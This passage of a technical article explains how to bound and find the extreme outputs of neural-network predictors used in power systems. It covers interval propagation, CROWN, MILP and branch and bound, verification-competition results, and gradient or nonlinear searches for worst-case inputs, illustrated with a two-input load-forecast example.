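| Fast-Lin (equal slopes) | 90 to 130 MW | 106 to 114 MW |
| CROWN with the adaptive rule | 80 to 130 MW | 106 to 114 MW |
| α-CROWN | 100 to 130 MW | 106 to 114 MW |

The three linear methods agree on the small box because it contains no unstable ReLU, and there they are exact.

A linear-programming solver can also compute bounds, with each ReLU enclosed in a triangle formed by the upper line and the two lower lines of slope 0 and 1. Xu and colleagues explain that the best slopes give the same bound as this linear program when both start from the same pre-activation limits. In deep networks, α-CROWN can give tighter bounds because it also optimises the limits l and u of the inner layers, which the linear program keeps fixed. It also runs well on graphics processors because its steps resemble the forward and backward passes of ordinary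 training.

### How the bounds loosen

Suppose a deeper network repeats the example's hidden weights, (1, 1) and (1, −1), in every layer, with constants large enough to keep all ReLUs on. Two such layers together double each input. If both inputs have radius 1, the true radius after two layers is 2, but the interval radius is 4, because it doubles at each layer. After four layers the true radius is 4 and the interval radius is 16, and after ten they are 32 and 1,024. The interval is then 32 times too wide, solely because interval arithmetic ignores cancellation. Backward substitution would give the exact range at any depth, because it multiplies the matrices first and takes absolute values only at the end.

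Mao and colleagues show that random weights behave in a similar way. They define tightness as the true radius divided by the interval radius, so 1 means the interval is exact. For an untrained network without activation functions, tightness falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the layer width, and exponentially with depth. With two layers of weights and 500 neurons between them, tightness is about 0.056, so the interval is about 18 times too wide. With 100 neurons instead, their formula gives 0.125. It implies at most 0.016 for four layers of weights with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. ReLUs improve tightness slightly, by a factor of about 1.4 in wide two-layer networks.

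The absolute width of the interval usually grows as well. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) describes how interval bounds "explode at initialization" in an untrained convolutional network, growing from one layer to the next. A narrower interval is not necessarily tighter, however, because halving every weight in a network without bias terms shrinks the interval and the true range by the same factor.

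The tightness of interval bounds depends heavily on how the network was trained. On one image classifier, Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.001 for very small input boxes after training on deliberately disturbed images, and 0.80 after training that penalised wide intervals. Interval bounds on a predictor trained only for accuracy are therefore likely to be very loose, unless the network is shallow.

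For the linear methods, looseness comes from unstable ReLUs. The gap between the upper line and the ReLU is largest at z = 0, where it equals u·|l|/(u + |l|). Doubling both l and u doubles this gap. In a deep network, these gaps widen the pre-activation limits of the next layer, which makes more of its ReLUs unstable and enlarges their gaps.

A larger input set has the same two effects. The table below shows them for boxes around the input (0.5, 0.2) in the two-input example, with the same limit on both inputs. The second column gives the highest forecast at a corner of the box. Any upper bound must be at least this high.

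| Limit on each input | Highest corner | Linear relaxation | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 112 MW | 112 MW | 114 MW |
| ±0.3 | 116 MW | 117.5 MW | 122 MW |
| ±0.5 | 120 MW | 123.5 MW | 130 MW |

Neither ReLU is unstable at ±0.1, one is at ±0.3, and both are at ±0.5. Over these three ranges, the difference between the linear bound and the best corner grows from 0 to 1.5 to 3.5 MW, while the difference for the interval bound grows from 2 to 10 MW. These methods can therefore certify a neighbourhood of one forecast much more easily than the whole operating domain.

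### What the methods cost, and when a loose bound is enough

According to Gowal and colleagues, interval propagation takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes through the network, so it adds almost no time to a forecast. CROWN is slower. For a network with m layers of n neurons and n outputs, its running time grows as m²·n³, so doubling the depth multiplies the time by four and doubling the width by eight. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on one processor core, it took an average of 3.6 seconds per image for a network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, and 49 seconds for six layers of 2,048. Predictors with layers of 100 neurons should take well under a second. α-CROWN repeats the backward substitution at every optimisation step, so 20 steps take at least 20 times as long as CROWN.

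For this reason, Giraud and colleagues used plain CROWN while training their optimal-power-flow networks. Training required new bounds repeatedly. They used the slower, tighter tools only on the finished networks.

For the two-input example, the interval bound of 140 MW is enough if the grid can absorb any forecast up to 145 MW. With a limit of 135 MW, the interval bound is too loose, but the linear relaxation is tight enough. With a limit of 125 MW, neither method can settle the question, and the engineer needs a more exact one. It makes sense to try the methods in this order, especially for a utility that checks hundreds of forecasts a day and can settle most of them with little computation.

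If the requirement concerns the difference between two outputs, such as the forecasts for two neighbouring hours, subtracting their separate bounds can give a looser bound than necessary. Gowal and colleagues instead merge the subtraction into the last layer, so that the difference becomes a single output with its own weights. Effects common to both hours then cancel before the method takes absolute values.

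### Bounding a dispatch problem with intervals

Interval propagation works on any calculation made of sums and simple functions, whether or not it was trained. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (Tekeler, Chevalier and colleagues, November 2025) uses it to bound a dispatch problem that contains no neural network. Security-constrained DC optimal power flow uses a linear approximation of the grid to look for the best generation schedule that still respects line limits after the loss of any one line on a list. Each such loss is called a contingency, and with thousands of contingencies, every line flow has to be checked thousands of times.

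The objective is the market surplus, which is the value of the electricity to consumers minus generation costs and penalties for power imbalances and overloaded lines. Tekeler and colleagues turned each penalty into a direct formula. The overload of a line, for example, is max(|flow| − limit, 0), which is a ReLU. The surplus is then a fixed function of generation and demand. Each of these varies between known limits, so the input set is a box, and interval propagation gives an upper bound on the surplus that any schedule can achieve.

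They tested 275 cases from a US Department of Energy competition, with grids of 3 to 8,316 buses. The largest grid had 11,972 lines and 6,289 contingencies. On grids of up to 617 buses, the commercial solver Gurobi could find the true optimum for comparison. The average gap between the interval bound and this optimum was below 3.98% for every grid size, and the largest gap was 22.56%, in a 617-bus case. For 617-bus grids, the interval computation on a graphics processor was on average about 15,000 times as fast as Gurobi, although it produced only a bound, while Gurobi produced an actual schedule. On the larger grids, Gurobi ran into memory limits, but interval propagation still worked, taking up to 23.8 seconds per time period on average.

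A gap of 4% is surprisingly small for a method this crude. The calculation has few successive steps, so errors have little chance to build up. The bound can combine the highest consumer value with the lowest generation cost, even though serving more demand requires more generation. The small gaps therefore suggest that generation cost little compared with the value assigned to consumption in these cases. Either condition may fail for a trained predictor. For grids above 617 buses, the tightness is unknown because there is no optimum to compare with.

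Even so, the bound alone was sometimes enough. If the upper bound on the surplus is negative, no schedule can make the surplus positive, so there is no need to search for the best one. The bound was negative for at least one time period in 89 of the 150 cases with more than 617 buses. Tekeler and colleagues propose the test as a quick screen before harder calculations, such as choosing which lines to switch off. They treated each time period separately, without the constraints that link one period to the next. Adding those constraints could only lower the achievable surplus, so a negative bound would remain valid.

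### What a current tool returns

Engineers can apply these methods without programming them by using MathWorks' *estimateNetworkOutputBounds*, a MATLAB function available since 2022. It takes a trained network and two arrays with the lower and upper limits of every input, and returns two arrays with lower and upper bounds on the output. For the two-input example, the limits would be (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and the function would return two numbers in megawatts. The user can supply many boxes at once, such as one for each hour of the coming day, and receives a pair of bounds for each.

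The documentation demonstrates the function on a regression network that estimates the angle of handwritten digits. The example allows each pixel to change by ±0.01 and, for ten images, plots the resulting range of angles beside the true angle. For a load forecaster, the same few lines of code would plot a guaranteed band around each hourly forecast.

The user can choose between CROWN and α-CROWN. α-CROWN gives tighter bounds but takes more time and memory. In MATLAB's own network format, the improvement applies to networks with ReLU layers or leaky ReLU layers, which have a small slope below zero. A separate interface, added in the first release of 2026, passes networks in ONNX and PyTorch formats to α,β-CROWN, an open-source verifier that can also split a problem into smaller cases. Tekeler and colleagues used the same verifier for their interval computations.

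MathWorks warns that the bounds may not be tight. The function returns no input that attains them, so a wide band may reflect either an unstable predictor or a loose relaxation. The company's worked example on aircraft collision avoidance shows how to tell these apart. It tries to prove that a network keeps recommending the same turn when the speeds of two aircraft are uncertain. At ±3%, CROWN proved this. At ±8%, CROWN returned "unproven", but α-CROWN succeeded, and so did CROWN after MathWorks cut one speed range in half. At ±25%, α-CROWN also failed, and a random search showed that the property was false by finding, on its eighth attempt, a pair of speeds that changed the recommendation.

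## The exact maximum and minimum

Linear relaxation proved that the two-input example never forecasts more than 130 MW on the full square of inputs, but it left undecided whether the forecast can exceed 125 MW. Exact methods settle such cases by treating each ReLU as a choice between two linear functions, one for on and one for off. They then show that no combination of choices gives a higher forecast than the highest one found. The number of combinations can double with every ReLU, so the running time depends largely on how many the solver can rule out without checking each one.

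### One binary variable for each ReLU

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) maximises or minimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Let z be the pre-activation of a ReLU, h its output, and l and u proved limits on z, with l below 0 and u above 0. A binary variable δ, which can only be 0 or 1, records whether the ReLU is off or on. Four inequalities then force h to equal max(0, z):

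h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·δ

h ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

If δ is 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z, this gives h = z, and h ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. If δ is 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0. Together with h ≥ 0, this gives h = 0, and h ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. The remaining inequality in each case holds automatically because z lies between l and u.

In the two-input example, both pre-activations run from −2 to 2. The complete program for the highest forecast is

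maximise 100 + 10·h1 + 10·h2

subject to

−1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1

z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2δ and h ≤ z + 2(1 − δ) for each ReLU

δ1 and δ2 are 0 or 1

A solver returns 120 MW, along with an input that produces it, such as (1, 1). Replacing "maximise" with "minimise" gives 100 MW.

*Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (2020) solves one maximisation program and one minimisation program per output, so a forecaster that returns 24 hourly loads needs 48 programs. The engineer can also maximise any weighted sum of outputs, such as the total energy forecast for the day. Linear constraints on the inputs, such as ramp limits, go into the program unchanged.

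The encoding is exact for ReLUs and other piecewise-linear functions. Sigmoid and tanh are curved, so a MILP can only approximate them.

### Why the limits l and u matter

A MILP solver starts by letting each δ take any value between 0 and 1, because the program is then an ordinary linear program and easy to solve. Eliminating δ from the last two inequalities gives

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

This is the upper line that CROWN uses for a ReLU, so the solver's first bound in the example is also 130 MW. The solver reaches this value at the input (1, 1), for instance, by setting δ2 to 1/2, halfway between off and on.

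If the engineer replaces −2 and 2 with −B and B for some larger B, the line rises and the first bound becomes 110 + 10·B, but the encoding remains correct and the final answer is still 120 MW.

| Limits on each pre-activation | First bound | Exact maximum |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 130 MW | 120 MW |
| −10 to 10 | 210 MW | 120 MW |
| −100 to 100 | 1,110 MW | 120 MW |

Starting from a bound of 1,110 MW, the solver can rule out very little until it has fixed most of the binary variables. Limits that are too narrow do more harm, because they cut off real inputs. With u = 0.5 for both ReLUs, the program excludes every input at which either sum exceeds 0.5, and the solver wrongly reports 110 MW as the exact maximum. The limits therefore have to come from a sound method such as interval propagation or CROWN. Solving a small linear program for each limit gives tighter values, but a network with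 300 ReLUs requires 600 of these programs before the main search begins.

Tight limits also remove binary variables, because only an unstable ReLU needs one. The small box from the previous section has no unstable ReLU, so one linear program gives its exact maximum of 114 MW.

How hard a problem is thus depends more on the number of unstable ReLUs than on the size of the network or the function it computes. One benchmark in the yearly verification competition is based on this fact. Ladner and colleagues describe a program, Relusplitter, that rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to prove. Such a rewrite is possible because t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), so a linear term can be replaced with two ReLUs that switch at t = 0.

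### Branch and bound

When the relaxed solution contains a fractional δ, the solver picks one ReLU and splits the problem into two branches, one with the ReLU off and one with it on. It bounds each branch separately and discards any whose bound is no higher than the best forecast already found. This method is called branch and bound. The two-input example needs only two splits.

| Branch | Linear upper bound on y | Highest value |
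|---|---|---|
| No split | 120 + 10·x1 | 130 MW |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 110 + 5·(x1 − x2) | 120 MW |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 110 + 15·x1 + 5·x2 | 130 MW |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 100 + 10·(x1 + x2) | 120 MW |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 100 + 20·x1 | 120 MW |

The solver first splits on the sign of x1 + x2. In the negative branch, the first ReLU outputs 0, and the upper line of the second gives a bound of 120 MW at (1, −1). The network also outputs 120 MW there, so that point is a witness for the bound. The solver can finish this branch without splitting on the second ReLU, because neither setting could give more than 120 MW.

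In the positive branch, the first ReLU outputs x1 + x2, but the second is still relaxed, and the upper bound stays at 130 MW. A second split, on the sign of x1 − x2, removes the last relaxation and gives both new branches an upper bound of 120 MW. The three cases cover the whole square, none exceeds 120 MW, and the network attains that value, so the maximum is exactly 120 MW. For the minimum, the first relaxation already gives a lower bound of 100 MW, which the network outputs at (−0.5, 0.2), so no split is necessary. The exact range is therefore 100 to 120 MW, which stays below the 125 MW limit.

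An engineer can also stop the search early. After the first split, the best forecast found is 120 MW and the unfinished branch has an upper bound of 130 MW, so the maximum lies between the two. In a larger problem, the upper bound at any moment is the highest bound among the unfinished branches, or the best forecast found if that is higher. Solvers usually report the best forecast found as the result and its distance to the upper bound as the "gap", but when the gap isn't zero, the guarantee has to use the upper bound.

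A solver can instead split the inputs. Cutting the square at x2 = 0 lowers the linear bound from 130 to 126.7 MW on both halves, but further cuts help less and less. In a square of side w at the corner (1, 1), the second ReLU is still unstable, and the linear bound is 120 + 5·w. This is 121.25 MW for w = 0.25, and no finite number of cuts brings it to exactly 120 MW. However, splitting inputs works for every activation function and can be faster when the network has few inputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes PyRAT, a tool that splits the inputs on smaller problems and the ReLUs on larger ReLU networks.

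Some tools compute the entire set of outputs instead of a bound. They pass the input set through the network layer by layer and cut it wherever a ReLU switches. In the example, the two diagonals cut the square into four triangles. The forecast is 100 MW throughout the left triangle and ranges from 100 to 120 MW in each of the others. This shows which inputs produce which forecasts, but the tool has to keep pieces that a search for the maximum alone would discard.

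### Yes/no solvers and bisection

Many verifiers check whether any input in X satisfies a stated condition, such as y ≥ 125, instead of maximising anything. They report "sat" (satisfiable) if such an input exists and "unsat" if none does. These words are easy to misread because the condition given to competition tools describes a violation, so "unsat" means that the predictor is safe.

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers find the answer by combining logical reasoning about on/off choices with arithmetic. Reluplex applied this approach to ReLU networks in 2017, and some of the same researchers followed it with Marabou in 2019. Both split a ReLU into its on and off cases only when necessary. They first ignore the relation between each z and h and look for numbers that satisfy the linear constraints alone. For y ≥ 125 in the example, one such solution has x1 = 1, x2 = 0, h1 = 2 and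 h2 = 0.5. Both ReLUs should output 1 at this input, so the solver changes one of the wrong values and adjusts the others to match. If the same ReLU's values are repeatedly wrong, the solver splits it.

The proof for 125 MW takes three short steps, starting from the requirement that h1 + h2 be at least 2.5:

1. If the first ReLU is off, h2 must be at least 2.5, but it cannot exceed 2. The first ReLU must be on.
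2. If the second ReLU is off, h1 must be at least 2.5, which is equally impossible. The second ReLU must be on.
3. If both are on, h1 + h2 equals 2·x1, so x1 would have to be at least 1.25, outside the input set.

Each contradiction yields a rule that holds for the rest of the search. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, stores these rules using a technique called conflict-driven clause learning. In a deep network, a rule learned in one part of the search can keep the solver from repeating the same failure in many others.

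An engineer can find the maximum with a yes/no solver by bracketing it and repeatedly halving the bracket. For example, if a test has found a forecast of 110 MW and linear relaxation has proved an upper bound of 130 MW, the maximum lies between those values.

| Can y reach this threshold? | Answer | Maximum lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 120 MW | Yes, at (1, 1) | 120 and 130 MW |
| 125 MW | No | 120 and 125 MW |
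| 122.5 MW | No | 120 and 122.5 MW |
| 121.25 MW | No | 120 and 121.25 MW |

After k questions, the bracket is at most 1/2ᵏ of its starting width, so eight questions reduce 20 MW to less than 0.1 MW. If a "yes" comes with a witness whose forecast is well above the threshold, the lower end can move up to that forecast. If the solver runs out of time, neither end can move. A higher threshold is usually easier to rule out, so the engineer can try 128 MW after a timeout at 125 MW. To find the minimum, the engineer can apply the same procedure to −y.

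Dutta and colleagues gave an early general statement of the problem in 2017. The user supplies a ReLU network, a set of inputs described by linear inequalities, and a tolerance. The algorithm must return an interval that contains every output and whose ends lie within the tolerance of the true minimum and maximum. They note that a single MILP could compute the maximum directly but can require a lot of computation, so their algorithm uses a MILP only for the yes/no checks between its local searches.

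At each step of the local search, the algorithm computes the slope at the current input and solves a linear program for the highest point on the same linear piece of the network. In the example, one step from (0.5, 0.2) leads to x1 = 1 and 120 MW. From (−0.5, 0.2), the slope is zero and the search is stuck at 100 MW. With a tolerance of 0.1 MW, the MILP then checks whether any input reaches 100.1 MW. It returns one on a sloping piece, and the next local step from there reaches 120 MW. A second check finds no input that reaches 120.1 MW, so the algorithm stops.

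In the worst case, this method is much slower than bisection, because each check might raise the threshold by only 0.1 MW. Going from 100 to 120 MW would then take 200 checks. The method works well when local search makes most of the progress toward the maximum, as it does here. Sherlock, which implements the method, scaled consistently to random networks of up to 250 neurons with sparse weights and up to 100 with dense weights. Dutta and colleagues also applied it to networks of up to 1,500 neurons. They report that Reluplex was significantly slower in their tests, but they could not compare the two tools on the problems used to test Reluplex because those problems were not public.

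### The first power-system framework

In their 2019 framework, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used the four inequalities above, with one binary variable for each ReLU, and solved the programs on a laptop with the commercial solver Gurobi. Unless they noted otherwise, they ran the solver until the gap was zero. For the classifiers they tested, safety meant "N-1 security": the grid stays within all limits after losing any one line on a list. The 14-bus case also required small-signal stability, meaning the grid settles again after a small disturbance.

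| Test case | Inputs | Hidden layers | Accuracy, dense | Accuracy, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-bus grid, DC | 4 | 3 × 50 | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| 162-bus grid, DC | 17 | 4 × 100 | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 14-bus grid, AC, with stability | 4 | 3 × 50 | not trained | 99.8% |
| 162-bus grid, AC, with uncertain power | 29 | 3 × 100 | not trained | 90.5% |

The accuracies are for test data. The 99.8% for the 14-bus grid is less impressive given that a classifier that labeled every point unsafe would have scored 99.0%.

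Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis made the programs easier to solve in two ways. They used interval propagation to tighten the bounds l and u, and they sparsified the network by repeatedly setting the smallest weights to zero and retraining until only 20% of the weights remained. The next table shows the effect of both on three problems, all with the power balance as an input constraint.

| Problem | Dense | Dense, interval limits | Sparse | Sparse, interval limits |
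|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-bus: highest wind infeed classed as safe | 6.5 s | 3.7 s | 0.4 s | 0.3 s |
| 9-bus: distance from zero generation and load to an unsafe point | 473.0 s | 817.9 s | 2.1 s | 1.6 s |
| 162-bus: distance from zero generation to a safe point | over 50 min | not reported | 22 s | 30 s |

Sparsification helped far more. It cut the hardest 9-bus problem from nearly 8 minutes to about 2 seconds and made the 162-bus problem solvable. Interval limits shortened most solves but lengthened two, even though tighter limits can only improve the relaxation. Those two probably took longer because the limits also change the order in which the solver splits the ReLUs, and a few unlucky early choices can multiply the number of branches.

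The sparse network is a different function from the dense one, so a proof about it applies to the network in use only if the operator replaces the dense network with the sparse one. Near zero generation and load on the 9-bus grid, the dense network slightly underestimated the safe region, while the sparse one slightly overestimated it, which is the more dangerous error.

All four case studies concern classifiers, but Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis explain how to apply the framework to regression. A predictor might estimate a security margin, such as the damping of the grid's slowest-settling oscillation. The same constraints give the smallest and largest margins the predictor can estimate over a region. The encoding of the hidden layers and the number of binary variables stay the same.

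### What current tools can solve

The yearly competition, VNN-COMP, runs verifiers on rented computers of equal cost. Each instance has a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout leaves the score unchanged. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

Eight teams submitted tools to the competition in 2025, and one withdrew. Kaulen and colleagues report 16 benchmarks in the regular track and 9 in an extended track. The regular track holds the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for. In July 2026 the competition ranked 13 tools. The table lists the seven tools ranked in 2025 and the newcomer that took second place in 2026.

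| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Instances solved in 2026 | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 3,164 | Linear bounds with branching |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 2 | 3,108 | Several kinds of bounds, MILP and branching |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 2,679 | Propagated sets with branching |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 2,637 | Clause learning with linear bounds |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1,991 | Propagated sets, exact or approximate |
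| CORA | 4 | 6 | 1,776 | Propagated sets with branching |
| nnenum | 6 | 11 | 1,378 | Propagated sets, exact or approximate |
| SobolBox | 7 | 12 | 559 | Sampling and local optimisation |

The winner solved 94% of the 3,373 instances in the 2026 regular track, leaving 209 open. α,β-CROWN combines the bounds of α-CROWN with branch and bound and runs on a graphics processor. For smaller networks it can also solve a MILP, using tight l and u from α-CROWN. Vibecheck came close behind, although its developers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. Marabou took part in neither year, so it can't be compared with the others on these results.

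A share of 94% is weak evidence about any particular predictor, because difficulty varies widely between benchmarks. On ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons each, three tools solved all 186 instances in 2026, with a limit of about two minutes per instance. When researchers first posed these problems in 2017, solving times ranged from seconds to days and some runs never finished. On networks with seven layers of 250 neurons and 784 or more inputs, the best tools solved 152 of 180 instances, with a limit of about 30 seconds per instance. On a benchmark of image classifiers that its designer selected to be hard, the winner solved 38 of 60 instances.

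The closest match to an energy predictor is a set of regression networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from 400 to 800 sensor values. Some of the properties to be verified require the estimate to stay within an expected range when the inputs lie in given ranges, and a load forecast could have the same kind of requirement. Seven tools solved all 62 instances. The competition also includes a benchmark based on AC optimal power flow.

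The 2026 results give some idea of how much branching adds to bounds alone. Ladner and colleagues include a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which searches for a violation and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It found 1,007 violations to the winner's 1,182, but proved only 544 properties to the winner's 1,982. The comparison somewhat understates what bounds alone can prove, because several benchmarks leave out the instances that CROWN can prove easily. On ACAS Xu, where most input sets are large, SuperSimple proved 54 properties and the leading tools proved 139.

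SobolBox searches for the highest and lowest outputs without proving that it has found them, and reports a property as proved if the range it found contains no violation. That range can be too narrow, and the tool's developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". On one benchmark it reported 9 properties as proved and received two penalties for wrong answers. An unproven yes/no result like this should not be used to move the upper end of a bisection. The same caution applies to any search that relies only on sampling, including the one in *A simple algorithm for output range analysis for deep neural networks* (2024), which aims to be widely applicable by making no assumptions about a network's internal architecture.

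### Choosing a method

Software requirements and licences limit the choice of tool. α,β-CROWN is open source but needs a Gurobi licence for some problems. NNV and CORA need MATLAB. PyRAT is closed source, with a free licence for academic research. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows MATLAB users how to run α,β-CROWN, the VNN-COMP winner, on one of the competition's benchmarks. One of NNV's options for large networks gives only a probabilistic guarantee, so users should check which method produced a result.

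The competition's original file format for properties could not express linear constraints between inputs, such as ramp limits or a power balance. Version 2.0, released in 2026, can express them, but some tools still fall back on the older version when a property contains a construct they do not support. An engineer who writes the MILP directly can include these constraints.

The fast bounds are worth computing first even when the engineer wants the exact range, because they supply the limits l and u and show how many ReLUs are unstable. The sizes in the table are rough guides based on the results above, because training and the width of the input set can matter as much as the number of neurons.

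| Network | Activation | Required answer | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any size that fits in memory | ReLU, sigmoid or tanh | Proof that a generous limit holds | Intervals, then CROWN or α-CROWN |
| Up to a few hundred unstable ReLUs | ReLU | Exact maximum and minimum, with the inputs that cause them | MILP, one maximisation and one minimisation per output |
| Hundreds to a few thousand ReLUs | ReLU | Yes or no for a tight limit | Linear bounds with branching on the ReLUs, as in α,β-CROWN |
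| Hundreds to a few thousand ReLUs | ReLU | Range to within a set tolerance | The same verifier, with bisection on the threshold |
| Few inputs, about five or fewer | ReLU, sigmoid or tanh | Range to within a set tolerance | Linear bounds with splitting of the inputs |
| Many inputs, moderate size | Sigmoid or tanh | Yes or no for a limit with some margin | Linear bounds with branching on the activations, as in α,β-CROWN |
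| Too large for the search to finish | Any | The best available guarantee | Branch and bound with a time limit, using the proved bound |

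## Finding and checking the inputs that give extreme forecasts

An exact solver that runs to completion returns the maximum and a witness, which is an input that produces it. Many predictors are too large for such a solver, or their outputs feed into physical equations that a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) cannot represent exactly. Engineers can still search for inputs that give high values in these cases, but a search alone gives only a lower bound on the maximum.

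| Method | What it needs from the network | What it proves about the maximum M |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Outputs | M is at least the highest output found |
| Gradient ascent with restarts | Outputs and slopes | M is at least the highest output found |
| Local nonlinear solver | Outputs, slopes and sometimes curvature | M is at least the highest output found |
| Exact solver, stopped early | All weights | M lies between the best output found and the proved upper bound |
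| Exact solver, run to the optimum | All weights | M equals the witness's output |

### Random sampling and gradient ascent

Random sampling works well when there are few inputs. In the two-input example, about 2.6% of the square gives a forecast above 119 MW, so 100 random samples have a 93% chance of landing there at least once. The chance falls quickly as inputs are added. If the worst case lies in a corner of a box with 20 inputs, only about one sample in a million has every input in the half of its range nearest that corner.

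The worst cases that Venzke and colleagues found lie on the boundary of the input set. Sampling underestimated the worst case by widely varying amounts across their grids. On a 9-bus grid with 3 loads, the worst of 100,000 samples exceeded a generator limit by 2.5 MW, while the exact worst case was 2.8 MW. On a 118-bus grid with 99 loads, the samples overloaded a line by at most 15.6 MW, while the exact worst case was 510.8 MW, 32.7 times larger.

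Gradient ascent starts from an input, computes the slope of the output with respect to each feature, and moves all the features a small step in the direction that raises the output. If a feature leaves its range, the search moves it back to the nearest limit. These steps repeat until the output stops rising. In the two-input example, the output is flat over a quarter of the square, and a search that starts there stays at 100 MW. A search that starts anywhere else reaches 120 MW, so five random starts have a 99.9% chance of finding the maximum.

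Larger networks can have many local peaks, and restarts may miss the highest one. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, compared gradient ascent with an exact solver on networks that predict DC optimal power flow. They searched for the loads that maximize the gap between the cost of the network's schedule and the lowest possible cost. The gradient search ran on 200 parallel threads, and the exact solver had a six-hour limit. The percentages in the table show how far total load could move. Each individual load could also vary by another 5%.

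| Grid and load range | Gradient ascent | Exact solver's best witness | Proved upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 buses, ±2% | $572,166 in 37 s | $572,464 in 7 min | $572,464 |
| 300 buses, ±5% | $572,166 in 49 s | $651,164 in 2.9 h | $651,164 |
| 300 buses, ±10% | $572,166 in 41 s | $596,983 at the time limit | $3.82 million |
| 1,354 buses, ±10% | $571,253 in 86 s | $353,196 at the time limit | $130 million |

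At ±2%, gradient ascent came within 0.1% of the true worst case. At ±5%, it returned the same value, which was 12% too low. Neither method did well at ±10%. That input set contains the ±5% set, so its worst case is at least the $651,164 found at ±5%, but the solver's best witness after six hours gave only $596,983. An engineer verifying nested input sets should therefore carry the best witness from each set over to the larger ones.

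On the 1,354-bus grid, gradient ascent found a much worse case in 86 seconds than the solver did in six hours. The proved upper bound was still more than 200 times as high as the value either method found, so the true worst case is known only very loosely. Chen, Zhao and colleagues then started the solver from the input that gradient ascent had found, which raised the result only slightly, to $571,716.

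Gradient ascent does not require access to the weights, because one can estimate each slope by changing an input slightly and running the forecaster again. In their 2019 tests on Swiss load, Chen and colleagues found that attacks caused similar errors whether they used estimated or exact slopes. A utility can therefore search for witnesses even if the vendor keeps the forecaster's weights secret.

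### What an exact solution adds

Solving a MILP to optimality finds an input in X and proves that no other input in X gives a higher output. Xu and Teng used this method for a load forecaster with only 70 ReLUs. They noted that gradient searches have difficulty finding the global optimum. When the true load is known, the largest error occurs at either the highest or the lowest forecast, so solving two MILPs gives the worst error for each hour.

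The proof covers only the inputs that the program allows. Venzke and colleagues shortened their programs by fixing every ReLU that was always on or always off across their training and test data, on average 56.5% of the ReLUs. This excludes any input at which a fixed ReLU would switch, so their maximum is exact for the whole input set only if no fixed ReLU switches within it. Their witnesses remain valid, but to prove that nothing worse exists, an engineer should fix a ReLU only when proved limits show that it cannot switch.

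### Local search in very large networks

The AC power-flow equations contain products of voltages with sines and cosines, which a MILP can only approximate. A nonlinear solver such as IPOPT can use the equations directly. It starts from one point and follows the derivatives of the objective and the constraints until it reaches a point that satisfies every constraint and that no small permitted change can improve.

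At each step, IPOPT can obtain the network's output and its derivatives from PyTorch, the software in which engineers train many networks, so it does not need the network's formula. Parker, Dowson and colleagues (2024), in *Formulations and scalability of neural network surrogates in nonlinear optimization problems*, call this a gray-box formulation. They used it to place networks of up to 592 million parameters inside a dispatch problem for a 37-bus grid. With a graphics processor and approximate second derivatives, the largest network took about one second. When they wrote out every layer as constraints instead, the solver failed at 7 million parameters.

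A solver without the network's formula cannot build a relaxation of the network, so it has no upper bound to compare its result with. It may miss a higher peak elsewhere in the input set, and the user could not tell from the result.

### Errors in a graph network for power flow

Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, applied this approach to CANOS-PF, a graph neural network with about 7.5 million parameters. The network passes numbers between neighbouring buses along the grid's lines. Parker trained it on 48,600 solved examples for a 14-bus grid to predict AC power-flow solutions.

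In one set of searches, Parker maximised the difference between the network's prediction and a power-flow solution, one output at a time. The searches could change the power and voltage settings at generator buses but not the loads. The largest errors were 3.4 per unit in reactive power (340 Mvar on the usual 100 MVA base) and 0.08 per unit in voltage.

In another set, Parker looked for the smallest change to a training input that would hide a voltage violation from an operator who relied on the network. The network had to predict a voltage of at least 0.94 per unit, the lower limit, while the power-flow solution gave 0.90 or less. Parker ran this search for each of 9 load buses from each of 10 training inputs, and 65 of the 90 searches converged. In one case, changing the voltage setting at bus 6 by 0.04 per unit hid a violation at bus 12. Most of the other solutions changed only two inputs.

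The 25 failed searches do not show that the network is safe in those cases, since a local solver can fail even where a suitable input exists. Similarly, some change smaller than 0.04 may hide a violation. Parker also expects that searches with variable loads would find larger errors.

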